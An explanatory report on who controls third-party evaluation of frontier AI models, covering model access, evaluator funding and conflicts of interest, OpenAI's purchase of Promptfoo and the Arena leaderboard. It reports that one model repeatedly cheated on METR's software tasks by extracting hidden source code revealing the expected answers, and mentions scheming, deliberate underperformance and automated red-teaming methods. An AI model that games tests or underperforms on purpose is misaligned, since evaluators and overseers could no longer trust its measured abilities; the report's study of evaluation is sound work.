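# Who Controls the Infrastructure for Third-Party AI Evaluation

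## What does it take to test an AI model from outside?

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model, or of its developer's safety practices, by an organisation that is neither the developer nor one of its customers. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best performance available at the time. Their developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as labs. The testers, known as evaluators, look for dangerous capabilities (such as helping to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network), misbehaviour such as deception, and safeguards that fail. The field is small and includes non-profits such as METR, which studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, as well as government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

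Labs test their own models too, usually with more staff and computing power than any outsider has. But a lab that judges whether its model is safe to release also wants to release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, made the same complaint at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

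*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their work with outside evaluators. Doubts remain about the field's independence, and many of them concern evaluation infrastructure, which is everything a test depends on, from access to the model to the right to publish the result. Evaluators seldom own all of this infrastructure, and the lab often owns, funds or grants a good part of it.

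### What evaluators test for

"Evaluation" covers several activities, and they need different things from a lab.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute had three OpenAI models attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way to break in. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results reflect their underlying ability rather than what a member of the public would get. Safeguard testing is done with the safeguards left on, to check whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether the filters around it (classifiers) catch what the model lets through.

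People confuse red teaming with safeguard testing because red teaming is a method evaluators often use to test safeguards. A red team tries to make a model misbehave or to defeat its protections, for instance by gradually wearing down its limits over a long conversation. Evaluators can also test a safeguard without red teaming, by giving the model a fixed list of requests. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, adversarial testing shows that safety training often makes only shallow changes and leaves harmful capabilities accessible.

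Propensity evaluations fall between these. They measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm.

Auditing a whole company is a much larger undertaking. As Brundage and colleagues define it, auditors use deep access to non-public information to verify a lab's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The audit covers how the lab guards its models against theft, which models it uses internally, and how its executives decide on a release. Little of this existed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They propose four levels of assurance and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest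 level, where auditors still take most of the company's statements at face value. They roughly estimate that such an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000.

### One test from start to finish

According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after the test began.

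SecureBio's testing depended on access that only OpenAI could grant. OpenAI provided the same underlying model in several configurations: one with the biological filters off, a "railfree" one with no biological safeguards in the model or around it, and others with the full protections that customers would get. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark, whereas comparable versions of earlier models had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The fully protected versions had refused throughout, so a tester with an ordinary customer account would probably not have noticed the problem.

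Next the evaluator picks or writes the tasks. Public test sets are easy to obtain, but a model may have trained on them, in which case its score is little evidence of how it would handle something new. Private tasks avoid that problem, but writing them takes scarce expertise. Turner (2026) noted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics for one of its internal tests. The lab can also shape the choice of tasks through the kind of assessment it asks for. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which outsiders check or rerun the lab's own tests, from work in which they choose their own methods.

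A harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records what happens, then runs the test. Public bodies offer some harnesses free, such as Inspect and Moonshot. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends both. The model normally stays on servers that the lab or its cloud provider controls, and the evaluator reaches it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. This gives the lab considerable practical influence over the test, even when it doesn't want to interfere. Brundage and colleagues list problems including very low limits on the number of requests, faults that appear only after hours of running, and weaker versions of the model that a provider swaps in without notice when its servers are overloaded.

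Grading can be simple when a program can check the answer. Otherwise the evaluator needs human experts or a second model to act as judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking a sample of the judge model's verdicts against human ones. It also advises keeping complete logs of the test and the grading, along with the exact model version, provider, code and settings, since nobody can interpret or repeat the result without them.

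Grading can require a lot of judgement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model repeatedly cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measurement of its ability therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts.

The lab usually sees a draft before publication. This is reasonable, since the draft may contain factual errors or details that would help an attacker. OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Sometimes the lab must also approve the text. For example, METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of METR's post. The contract determines how much a lab may remove at this stage.

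The last step is usually a summary in the system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on outside tests by the AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception. The lab decides what goes into the card, and some cards mention outside evaluators without naming them. An evaluator may also publish its own account, as SecureBio did fifteen days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

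| Step | What it takes | Who can supply it | What the lab may control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Model versions, accounts, documents, staff time | The lab; for released models, also cloud providers | Which versions, how deep, for how long |
| Tasks | Test items and subject experts | Evaluators, universities, governments, data-labelling firms (which sell labs human-written or human-graded data), labs | Whether outsiders rerun its tests or bring their own |
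| Running the test | Harness and computing power | Governments, non-profits, software and cloud companies, labs | Request limits, server reliability, sometimes the harness |
| Grading | Checking programs, human graders or a judge model | Evaluators, outside experts, data-labelling firms, labs | The judge model, if the lab made it; sight of the tested model's reasoning |
| Records | Storage and complete logs | Evaluators, software and cloud companies, labs | Its own copy of the traffic, and whether it trains on it |
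| Draft review | Time and legal permission | The lab, under its contract with the evaluator | Corrections, delay, approval |
| Publication | An outlet and the right to use it | Labs, evaluators, governments | The wording of the system card |

Any of these steps can give someone else control over an evaluation. An evaluator with no lab among its owners may still need a lab's permission to begin, its servers to continue and its approval to publish. How much each dependency matters seems to depend mostly on whether the evaluator could go elsewhere. An evaluator can replace an unsuitable harness, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model. Open-weight models avoid this dependency because their developers have published the weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run them.

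### How deep access goes

Brundage and colleagues sort access into four kinds:

- Black-box access lets the evaluator send inputs to a system and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the workings, such as the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), the probabilities behind its choice of words, or some of its internal activity.
- White-box access opens up the full internal activity, the weights and the architecture.
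- "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documentation, logs, company records, versions with safeguards removed, and the ability to train the model further in custom ways.

Grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate, and a lab can combine it with any of the others. In June 2026, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol combined ordinary use of the model, its raw chain of thought, a railfree version and OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire. This was well beyond the norm Brundage and colleagues had described in January, when most evaluators had only black-box access and rarely, if ever, saw a chain of thought.

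People disagree about how much access a lab should give outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, because training data and weights are valuable and a leak could do harm. Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to convince a sceptic, in secure settings that protect the lab's secrets. The disagreement is partly about what a test is for. Black-box access can be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, because one success proves it. Ruling out a dangerous capability is far harder, since a failure may reflect poor prompting, too little time or a model that is deliberately underperforming. Software that keeps each side's material hidden from the other during a test may narrow the disagreement. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this, though only on small systems that were not in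 commercial use.

### Who relies on the results

Most people who depend on an evaluation cannot check it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps six types of actor by what each can observe. Labs see the most, because they have their own user data, internal red-team results and commercial figures as well as everything public. Evaluators design tests and publish scores. Consumers learn the scores from leaderboards (public rankings of models) and the news, and use them as a stand-in for qualities they cannot judge directly. Regulators rely on leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and press coverage, and cannot directly observe what a model can do. Funders watch scores, adoption, media sentiment and past incidents. The media see scores, market shifts, incidents and regulatory action, and choose which to amplify.

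Influence also runs in the other direction. High scores attract customers and capital, and labs adjust their training to raise their scores. Dave and colleagues simulated these loops with six labs, 51 groups of consumers and one evaluator. They treat the output as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence about real markets, and they leave open when an evaluator's independence changes the outcome. Still, the map shows why permission to publish matters. If an evaluator's finding stays inside the lab, regulators, customers and investors go on acting as if nobody had found anything.

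### Independence and conflict of interest

An evaluator can be independent in one way but not another, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of independence. Independence of ownership means no lab owns or governs the evaluator. Financial independence means its income does not depend on the labs it tests. Independence of access means it can get what it needs without a lab's goodwill, and would keep that access after an unwelcome finding. Independence of publication means it decides for itself what to publish and when.

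Evaluators often give up one kind of independence to gain another. The AI Security Institute is part of a British government department and no lab owns it, but it needed OpenAI's agreement to test OpenAI's models with their safeguards off. A researcher with an ordinary account can publish without anyone's approval, but gets black-box access at most and may have to break the lab's terms of use to run a serious attack. METR's deeper access came with less freedom to publish. OpenAI had a right of approval, which METR attributed to the sensitive information OpenAI had shared.

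A conflict of interest is an arrangement that gives someone whose judgement others rely on a reason to judge one way rather than another. It can exist without affecting the judgement, so pointing to one does not prove bias. Dave and colleagues see a possible conflict where evaluators take payment from the labs they test or sell them services. Brundage and colleagues add that a conflict can arise without money, because an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab that will supply it.

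Proving bias requires different evidence, such as results that shift with who pays or who holds the right of approval. Single cases are limited evidence. The post that OpenAI reviewed and approved reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness, and SecureBio called the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's own safeguards its most consequential finding. Both findings count against the idea that labs always suppress bad news, but because both were made public, they cannot show how many others were not.

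## Which organisations test frontier models, and who funds them?

Labs carry out most of the tests that their own system cards report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, an average of 2.2 per card against 4.7 done in-house. There must be far fewer than 166 outside organisations, because the same evaluators appear in several labs' cards. The count also gives a quick check the same weight as weeks of testing.

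Some of these evaluators take money from labs whose models they help to evaluate. The same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides funding across the field. The researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders had picked evaluators at random. Most specialised fields would probably show the same result, since donors choose their causes deliberately. The finding shows that outside evaluation depends on a few funders, but it does not show that they influence the results.

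The study could only map what evaluators and funders disclose. Google DeepMind, for example, often leaves its outside assessors unnamed, according to Brundage and colleagues, so nobody can trace their funders. System cards also leave out much of the work that outsiders do on their own initiative. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Goswami and colleagues (2025) compared what labs and outsiders publish on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. They found that the labs' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while outsiders covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance more broadly and rigorously. So the 32% figure probably understates outside testing overall. It is a better guide to testing before release, which outsiders can seldom do without the lab's help.

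### The main evaluators

Private evaluators often concentrate on particular risks, as Brundage and colleagues note.

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff, so it is far smaller than the companies it assesses. It relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, and its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute.

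Apollo Research's work on deception focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge of it. It began as a non-profit project, partly funded by an Open Philanthropy grant (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It expected demand for its evaluations to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y funded a new product arm, which is building tools to monitor AI coding agents, while philanthropy still pays for some of the governance work and research. To protect its purpose, the company reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. A second seat will be reserved on the same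 terms once the board reaches six. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it planned to open a Washington office that June in response to interest from the US government.

SecureBio earns some of its money from governments. SecureBio (2026) announced in February 2026 that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats. It had earlier won a similar award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio is doing the European work as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety and works with labs and governments. FAR.AI announced its own donor funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

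Irregular is a cybersecurity company that has published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5. Transluce is a non-profit research group that builds tools for examining how models behave.

Related organisations draw on the same donors. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress and runs benchmarks, received $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two smaller grants from Coefficient Giving earlier that year, bringing the 2026 total to about $26.1 million. Coefficient Giving is by far the biggest funder of AI safety work and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. METR's list of named supporters does not include Coefficient Giving, but it does include pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors. Dependence on a few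 donors therefore varies considerably between evaluators.

### Money from labs, donors and governments

A lab may pay the evaluator. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, subsidised use of its models or both, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some assessors decline on principle. OpenAI also promises that no payment depends on the results.

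Three of the best-known evaluators have published different policies on payment from labs. METR takes no money from them. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without charge. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the company generally charges the market rate.

| Evaluator | Lab money for an evaluation | Other stated limits |
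|---|---|---|
| METR | None, though it uses free tokens | No donations that frontier-lab employees make or direct |
| SecureBio | Costs only, for some engagements | Discloses funding, or its absence, in every public report; no developer may control its research |
| Apollo Research | Fair market value | No other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates; staff with a financial interest in a company sit out its evaluation |

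SecureBio and Apollo Research both refuse payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, in line with OpenAI's promise. This removes the most direct financial pressure within a single contract, but a lab can still choose not to rehire an evaluator after a damaging report.

Apollo Research defends charging labs on the ground that evaluation should become an industry like more established ones, where people are paid fairly for their work. It considers this the right arrangement until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms. The argument has some merit, because a field that relies on donors can grow only as fast as they allow, and labs compete for the same staff. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an earlier appeal for donations to METR, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruitment to some degree, given how quickly pay at AI companies was rising. METR, by contrast, regards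 funding independent of the labs as crucial to its freedom to choose research directions and to the accuracy of its work.

Government money lets evaluators avoid depending on labs. Besides the contracts already mentioned, METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks. Donors sometimes pay for work that a government needs. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, describes one grant for evaluations of manipulation that FAR.AI is developing for a consortium of the EU AI Office, and another of $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force on the same subject. The task force was meant to give the Office usable measures before its enforcement powers took effect in August. A regulator in this position depends partly on the priorities of private donors, though not on the companies it regulates.

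### Free model use as payment

Labs charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text. Testing an agent can take a great many tokens because the tasks are long and the evaluator has to repeat them. Free tokens or credits can therefore be worth a lot.

METR has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which it uses for general research and engineering as well as evaluations. It calls the free tokens "significant" but doesn't count them as funding, so it can say that it has accepted no funding from AI companies. The distinction is reasonable, since METR can't pay salaries with tokens. But the tokens still save METR money, and a lab can stop supplying them. Barnes had openly listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives, along with its willingness at the time to take donations from some individual lab employees. METR no longer accepts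 those donations, but it still accepts free tokens.

How much control an evaluator has over credits from a provider depends on their terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies such credits as giving the evaluator at most partial control. It classifies a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the funding lasts, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will.

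The terms are often unclear even on paper. *After the Award* (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to frontier AI, and coded each programme's public terms twice. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last. Five to seven, depending on the coding, did not state who was liable or accountable for how people used it. In eight or nine, the public terms did not clearly show how a winner could use the award as intended without relying on their institution. The paper does not claim that academics run into trouble in all these cases. But a team that doesn't know when its access will end cannot safely plan to test the next model, let alone run a study that might embarrass the provider.

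### Donors, board members and careers

An evaluator that refuses a lab's money can still have other ties to it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations. The forum had just published an open letter on evaluators who work inside labs, calling for labs to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman, who has been mapping the links between AI companies, charities and academic research, doubts that the forum's own members meet this description.

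Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that those charities help to set up evaluation organisations, and that staff move freely between all three. Page Hedley, for instance, is chief executive of the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and helped to found a forecasting institute that also receives money from the same donor network. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. In Bak-Coleman's view, placing a non-profit between investors and evaluators does not remove the connection between them. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if investors in oil companies funded a charity that funded the organisations that check on oil companies.

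Bak-Coleman borrows the standard for judging this from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. This is a shrewd choice because it covers the appearance of independence as well as the reality. It also gives Bak-Coleman an answer to two expected replies, that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold theirs. Both may be true of individuals without changing the structure.

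The evaluators' published rules address some conflicts of interest. METR declines donations from lab employees, discloses the conflicts it cannot remove, and says that accuracy and impartiality are its highest priority. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. But neither rule, as published, covers a foundation whose main donor owns shares in a lab. That gap could become more important. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, and projects that this could amount to $37.8 billion. The pledge names no recipients. METR's rule would bar gifts that the founders made or directed to METR, but it is less clear whether it would bar money they gave to a pooled fund that others allocate.

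The map of connections is weak evidence that results are distorted. Bak-Coleman does not present it as exhaustive, and many of the links are several steps removed from any test. It is also hard to tell which way these links would bias results. A donor who owns AI shares has a financial reason to welcome good news about a lab, while a donor who fears an AI catastrophe might be more willing to fund people who find danger, and the same person can be both. Bak-Coleman's case is strongest as an argument about legitimacy, because people who cannot check an evaluation themselves have to judge the evaluator partly by its connections.

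### The political criticism

Some politicians and executives have a separate objection to the evaluators' beliefs and ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties both to the companies they would police and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. Many of the movement's supporters have long regarded advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. Some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing groups as too closely tied to the top labs.

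Much of the criticism concerned METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to join METR. METR's spokesperson told Axios that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended, and METR has pointed out that it takes no funding from frontier labs. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small, and that people from the labs are well suited to judging what models can do.

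The timing fairly answers the charge that the investigator was married to an OpenAI board member during the investigation, but it answers the general worry about close personal ties less fully. The shortage of expertise is also a real constraint. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and most places to learn are labs or organisations that work with them. Banning anyone who has worked at a lab would leave the evaluators with much less skill.

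Some alternatives would make evaluators less independent. The White House favours letting the industry find ways to police itself, Curi reported, and Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. Labs have the expertise to do this, but they are also competitors, and Musk owns one of them. Contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients, would bring in people from outside the small AI safety community, but they would have other commercial ties.

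### Who is missing

Evaluation capacity is also concentrated geographically. The non-profit NTI (2026) and its partner Concordia AI brought together people who run biological evaluations at organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Many of these evaluators exchange little technical information, and their different methods can make findings about the same model look inconsistent. China develops many frontier models but lags on independent assessment, according to Brundage and colleagues.

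Countries outside this group can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. Adan and colleagues separate authority over design (deciding what to test and how to score it) from authority over infrastructure (controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access). They examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African researchers led the design of eight, but fully controlled the infrastructure in only two: a speech-recognition project by Sunbird AI in Uganda, and SAfriSenti, a South African project. Adan and colleagues rated only these two as highly independent.

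This is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The informative part is that projects that controlled their own design were still at most partly independent when others supplied the infrastructure. The Uhura benchmark, for example, came from an African research community but tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their commercial APIs, with free credits from OpenAI. AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, relied on credits from two providers. IrokoBench relied on credits from five, and its team had to apply to each one separately.

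More computing power would not solve everything. One Sunbird study, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant, used only about 20 hours of processor time on advanced AI chips. A Barcelona team's study of ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. African clinicians supplied the scans and were credited as co-authors, but the Barcelona team designed the study and did the analysis. None of the twelve projects documented access to a model before its release, so their findings could only arrive after the lab had decided to release it.

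Joint testing by governments is divided in a similar way. Adan and colleagues also coded who did what in three joint tests by the ten members of the international network of state AI institutes. In all three, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, began by marking up model answers in Kiswahili and later built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but no document shows it running a model. No document shows Canada running one either, so national wealth cannot be the whole explanation. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

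In the third exercise, which tested AI agents, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network to check the Telugu and Hindi results. Kenya could check the Kiswahili results, but it used scoring tools that the lead institutes had built.

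## Who owns the testing software and the public leaderboards?

Like Kenya's institute, which relied on scoring tools that others had built, most evaluators run at least part of their tests on someone else's software. Most people learn how models compare from published rankings. The ownership of both the software and the rankings has changed considerably since 2025. Investors have turned Arena, the best-known public ranking, into a company worth over a billion dollars, and OpenAI has bought Promptfoo, a testing tool that its competitors also use.

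### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo is a free harness for testing applications built on language models. A developer writes a file listing the prompts, models, test cases and grading criteria. Promptfoo sends the prompts to each model, has a program or a judge model grade the answers, and shows the results side by side.

Promptfoo also does automated red teaming. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, the software sends an application the kinds of messages a hostile user would. When an attack works, the software records it, analyses why it worked and uses the result to refine the next attempt. It tests for general weaknesses, such as leaks of private data, and for failures specific to one product, such as a homework tutor that offers political opinions.

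Ian Webster started Promptfoo in his spare time while leading an engineering team at the chat company Discord, and founded a company around it with Michael D'Angelo in 2024. Published user counts vary, partly because they come from different dates. In July 2025 the company's lead investor, Insight Partners, reported over 100,000 developers in *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025). The founders gave a figure of over 125,000 when they announced the same funding round, and The Next Web was still quoting it in March 2026. By then, Webster and D'Angelo had reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 were active each month.

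The founders also said in March 2026 that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 (at least 125 companies) relied on Promptfoo. In July 2025 they had counted just over 30. Some of the increase may come from a change in what they counted, since the earlier figure covered only companies running Promptfoo's platform in production.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy the company. It did not disclose a price, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cited a valuation of $86 million after the 2025 round. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and run AI agents. Automated red teaming would become a standard part of Frontier, with reports to help customers document their tests for compliance. OpenAI also promised to keep developing the open-source project, which Webster and D'Angelo said would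 continue to support a range of providers.

The deal seems to have closed within about a week. In a notice dated 16 March on the project's front page, Promptfoo announced that it had joined OpenAI, and it now describes itself on its website as part of OpenAI.

OpenAI has kept the main promise so far. The code is still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and the documentation still explains how to have an Anthropic model grade the results. The cumulative number of contributors rose from about 248 in March to 323 by August, though this count can only go up.

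OpenAI has even given up one of its own products, OpenAI Evals, in favour of Promptfoo. Evals was a hosted service that ran on OpenAI's servers and could also test other companies' models. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding Evals down and recommended Promptfoo instead. It made existing tests read-only on 31 October and set the shutdown for 30 November. Customers could recreate their tests by hand in Promptfoo, but OpenAI warned that some scores might differ and that customers should validate any rebuilt grader before relying on it. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, warned that a company's release process might keep approving software after the tests had stopped running. The owner of a hosted tool can set a shutdown date for all its users, but OpenAI couldn't do this for the parts of Promptfoo that run on a user's own computer.

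The Frontier plan is harder to follow from outside. OpenAI now offers large customers a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming. OpenAI's *Red teaming* presents Promptfoo as the open-source option beside it, but does not explain whether the two share code. Customers may not use the managed service to analyse or report vulnerabilities in open-source or third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. This restriction would matter to an outside evaluator, and Promptfoo's MIT licence does not contain it.

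### What the owner of a tool can change

The owner's most important power may be setting the defaults, since many users never change them. Promptfoo runs tests on the user's machine, but it needs another model to write attacks and grade the answers. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* explains where that work is done. If the user has no OpenAI key or login, Promptfoo's servers do it, and they receive the prompt, the tested model's response and the grading criteria. If the user has an OpenAI key, the work goes through their OpenAI account. In both cases, the work now goes to OpenAI or a company it owns, even when the model under test is Anthropic's or Google's.

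Promptfoo's default grader means that an OpenAI model will often grade answers from competitors' models. Users can choose another grader with one line of configuration. The default is not a sign of interference, because Promptfoo favoured OpenAI's models long before the purchase.

Promptfoo's tests for harmful content and bias, and several of its methods for breaking through safeguards, work only through Promptfoo's servers unless a company installs the enterprise version on its own premises. OpenAI controls the service that writes the attacks for these tests, and the open licence covers only the software that requests them.

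Promptfoo also collects usage data by default. Its *Telemetry* page lists the commands people run, the types of check they use, and an email address if the user has stored one. The data doesn't include prompts, model outputs or test cases, and users can switch the collection off. OpenAI could not learn from these records how a competitor's model had scored, but it could learn which companies were testing for what, which has some commercial value. The privacy notice that Promptfoo updated four days after the announcement allows it to share personal information with its corporate group. The notice does not cover information that Promptfoo processes for business customers, whose instructions govern how that information is used.

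OpenAI could also influence what Promptfoo's staff work on. According to Promptfoo's *Release Notes*, it added support for new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in November 2025 alone. If Promptfoo began adding support for competitors' models a few weeks later than for OpenAI's, comparisons between them would suffer, without OpenAI having broken any promise.

Under the licence, OpenAI cannot withdraw the rights it grants over versions already published, so if it neglected or closed the project, others could continue from a copy. They would not have the hosted services, the name or the team, which had grown to 23 people by the time of the sale. The licence also does not oblige OpenAI to release future versions on the same terms.

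It is less clear how much this matters for testing frontier models. Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* describes a tool for application developers and businesses, most of whom are checking products they have built on a lab's model. Evaluators testing an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities can use other harnesses. The conflict seems more serious for Frontier's customers. A bank could one day test an OpenAI agent with OpenAI's software, have an OpenAI model grade the results, and show the report to its regulator. Even if the report were accurate, it should not count as outside evidence.

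### Other buyers, and a public alternative

Other evaluation-tool companies have lost their independence. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, which made tools for evaluating language-model applications, and Humanloop closed its platform. That year the cloud company CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, whose software tracks training runs and test results. Security firms also bought two companies that sold automated red teaming. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and F5 bought CalypsoAI.

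Dynatrace, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, made the largest of the 2026 deals, which involved no lab. It agreed in August to pay $915 million for Arize, whose platform evaluates AI applications and agents (Whiting, 2026, *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*). The purchase was reported complete in October (Daws, 2026, *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*). A month earlier, a company called Beacon had bought the red-teaming firm Haize Labs to work on 45 software companies (Dina, 2026, *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*).

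These buyers have different interests. Dynatrace does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build frontier models, so it has little reason to favour either. CoreWeave doesn't build them either, but it rents computing power to labs, so some of the companies whose models its software helps test are also very large customers. Beacon's purchase raises more concern about capacity than bias, because any time the testers spend on Beacon's software companies leaves less for frontier models.

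An evaluator who wants to avoid this can use a public harness. The AI Security Institute released Inspect in May 2024, also under the MIT licence. Inspect runs models from competing labs, gives agents tools inside a sealed-off environment and logs their actions in detail. METR built its own harness, Vivaria, but has been moving to Inspect.

Inspect's users have the same formal rights as Promptfoo's, but the owners' incentives differ. The AI Security Institute sells no model and needs a good harness for its own work, so its interests mostly match those of other evaluators. Public ownership carries a different risk. The British government could cut the institute's budget or change its priorities, and evaluators elsewhere would have no say. The licence would let them keep the code, but somebody would have to pay people to maintain it.

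### How Arena ranks models

A leaderboard gives its owner a different sort of power, because few readers check how the ranking was produced. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site names the models only after the vote.

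Arena turns the votes into scores with a method much like the one used for chess ratings. If model A has score *R*<sub>A</sub> and model B has score *R*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time, and a lead of 15 points only about 52%.

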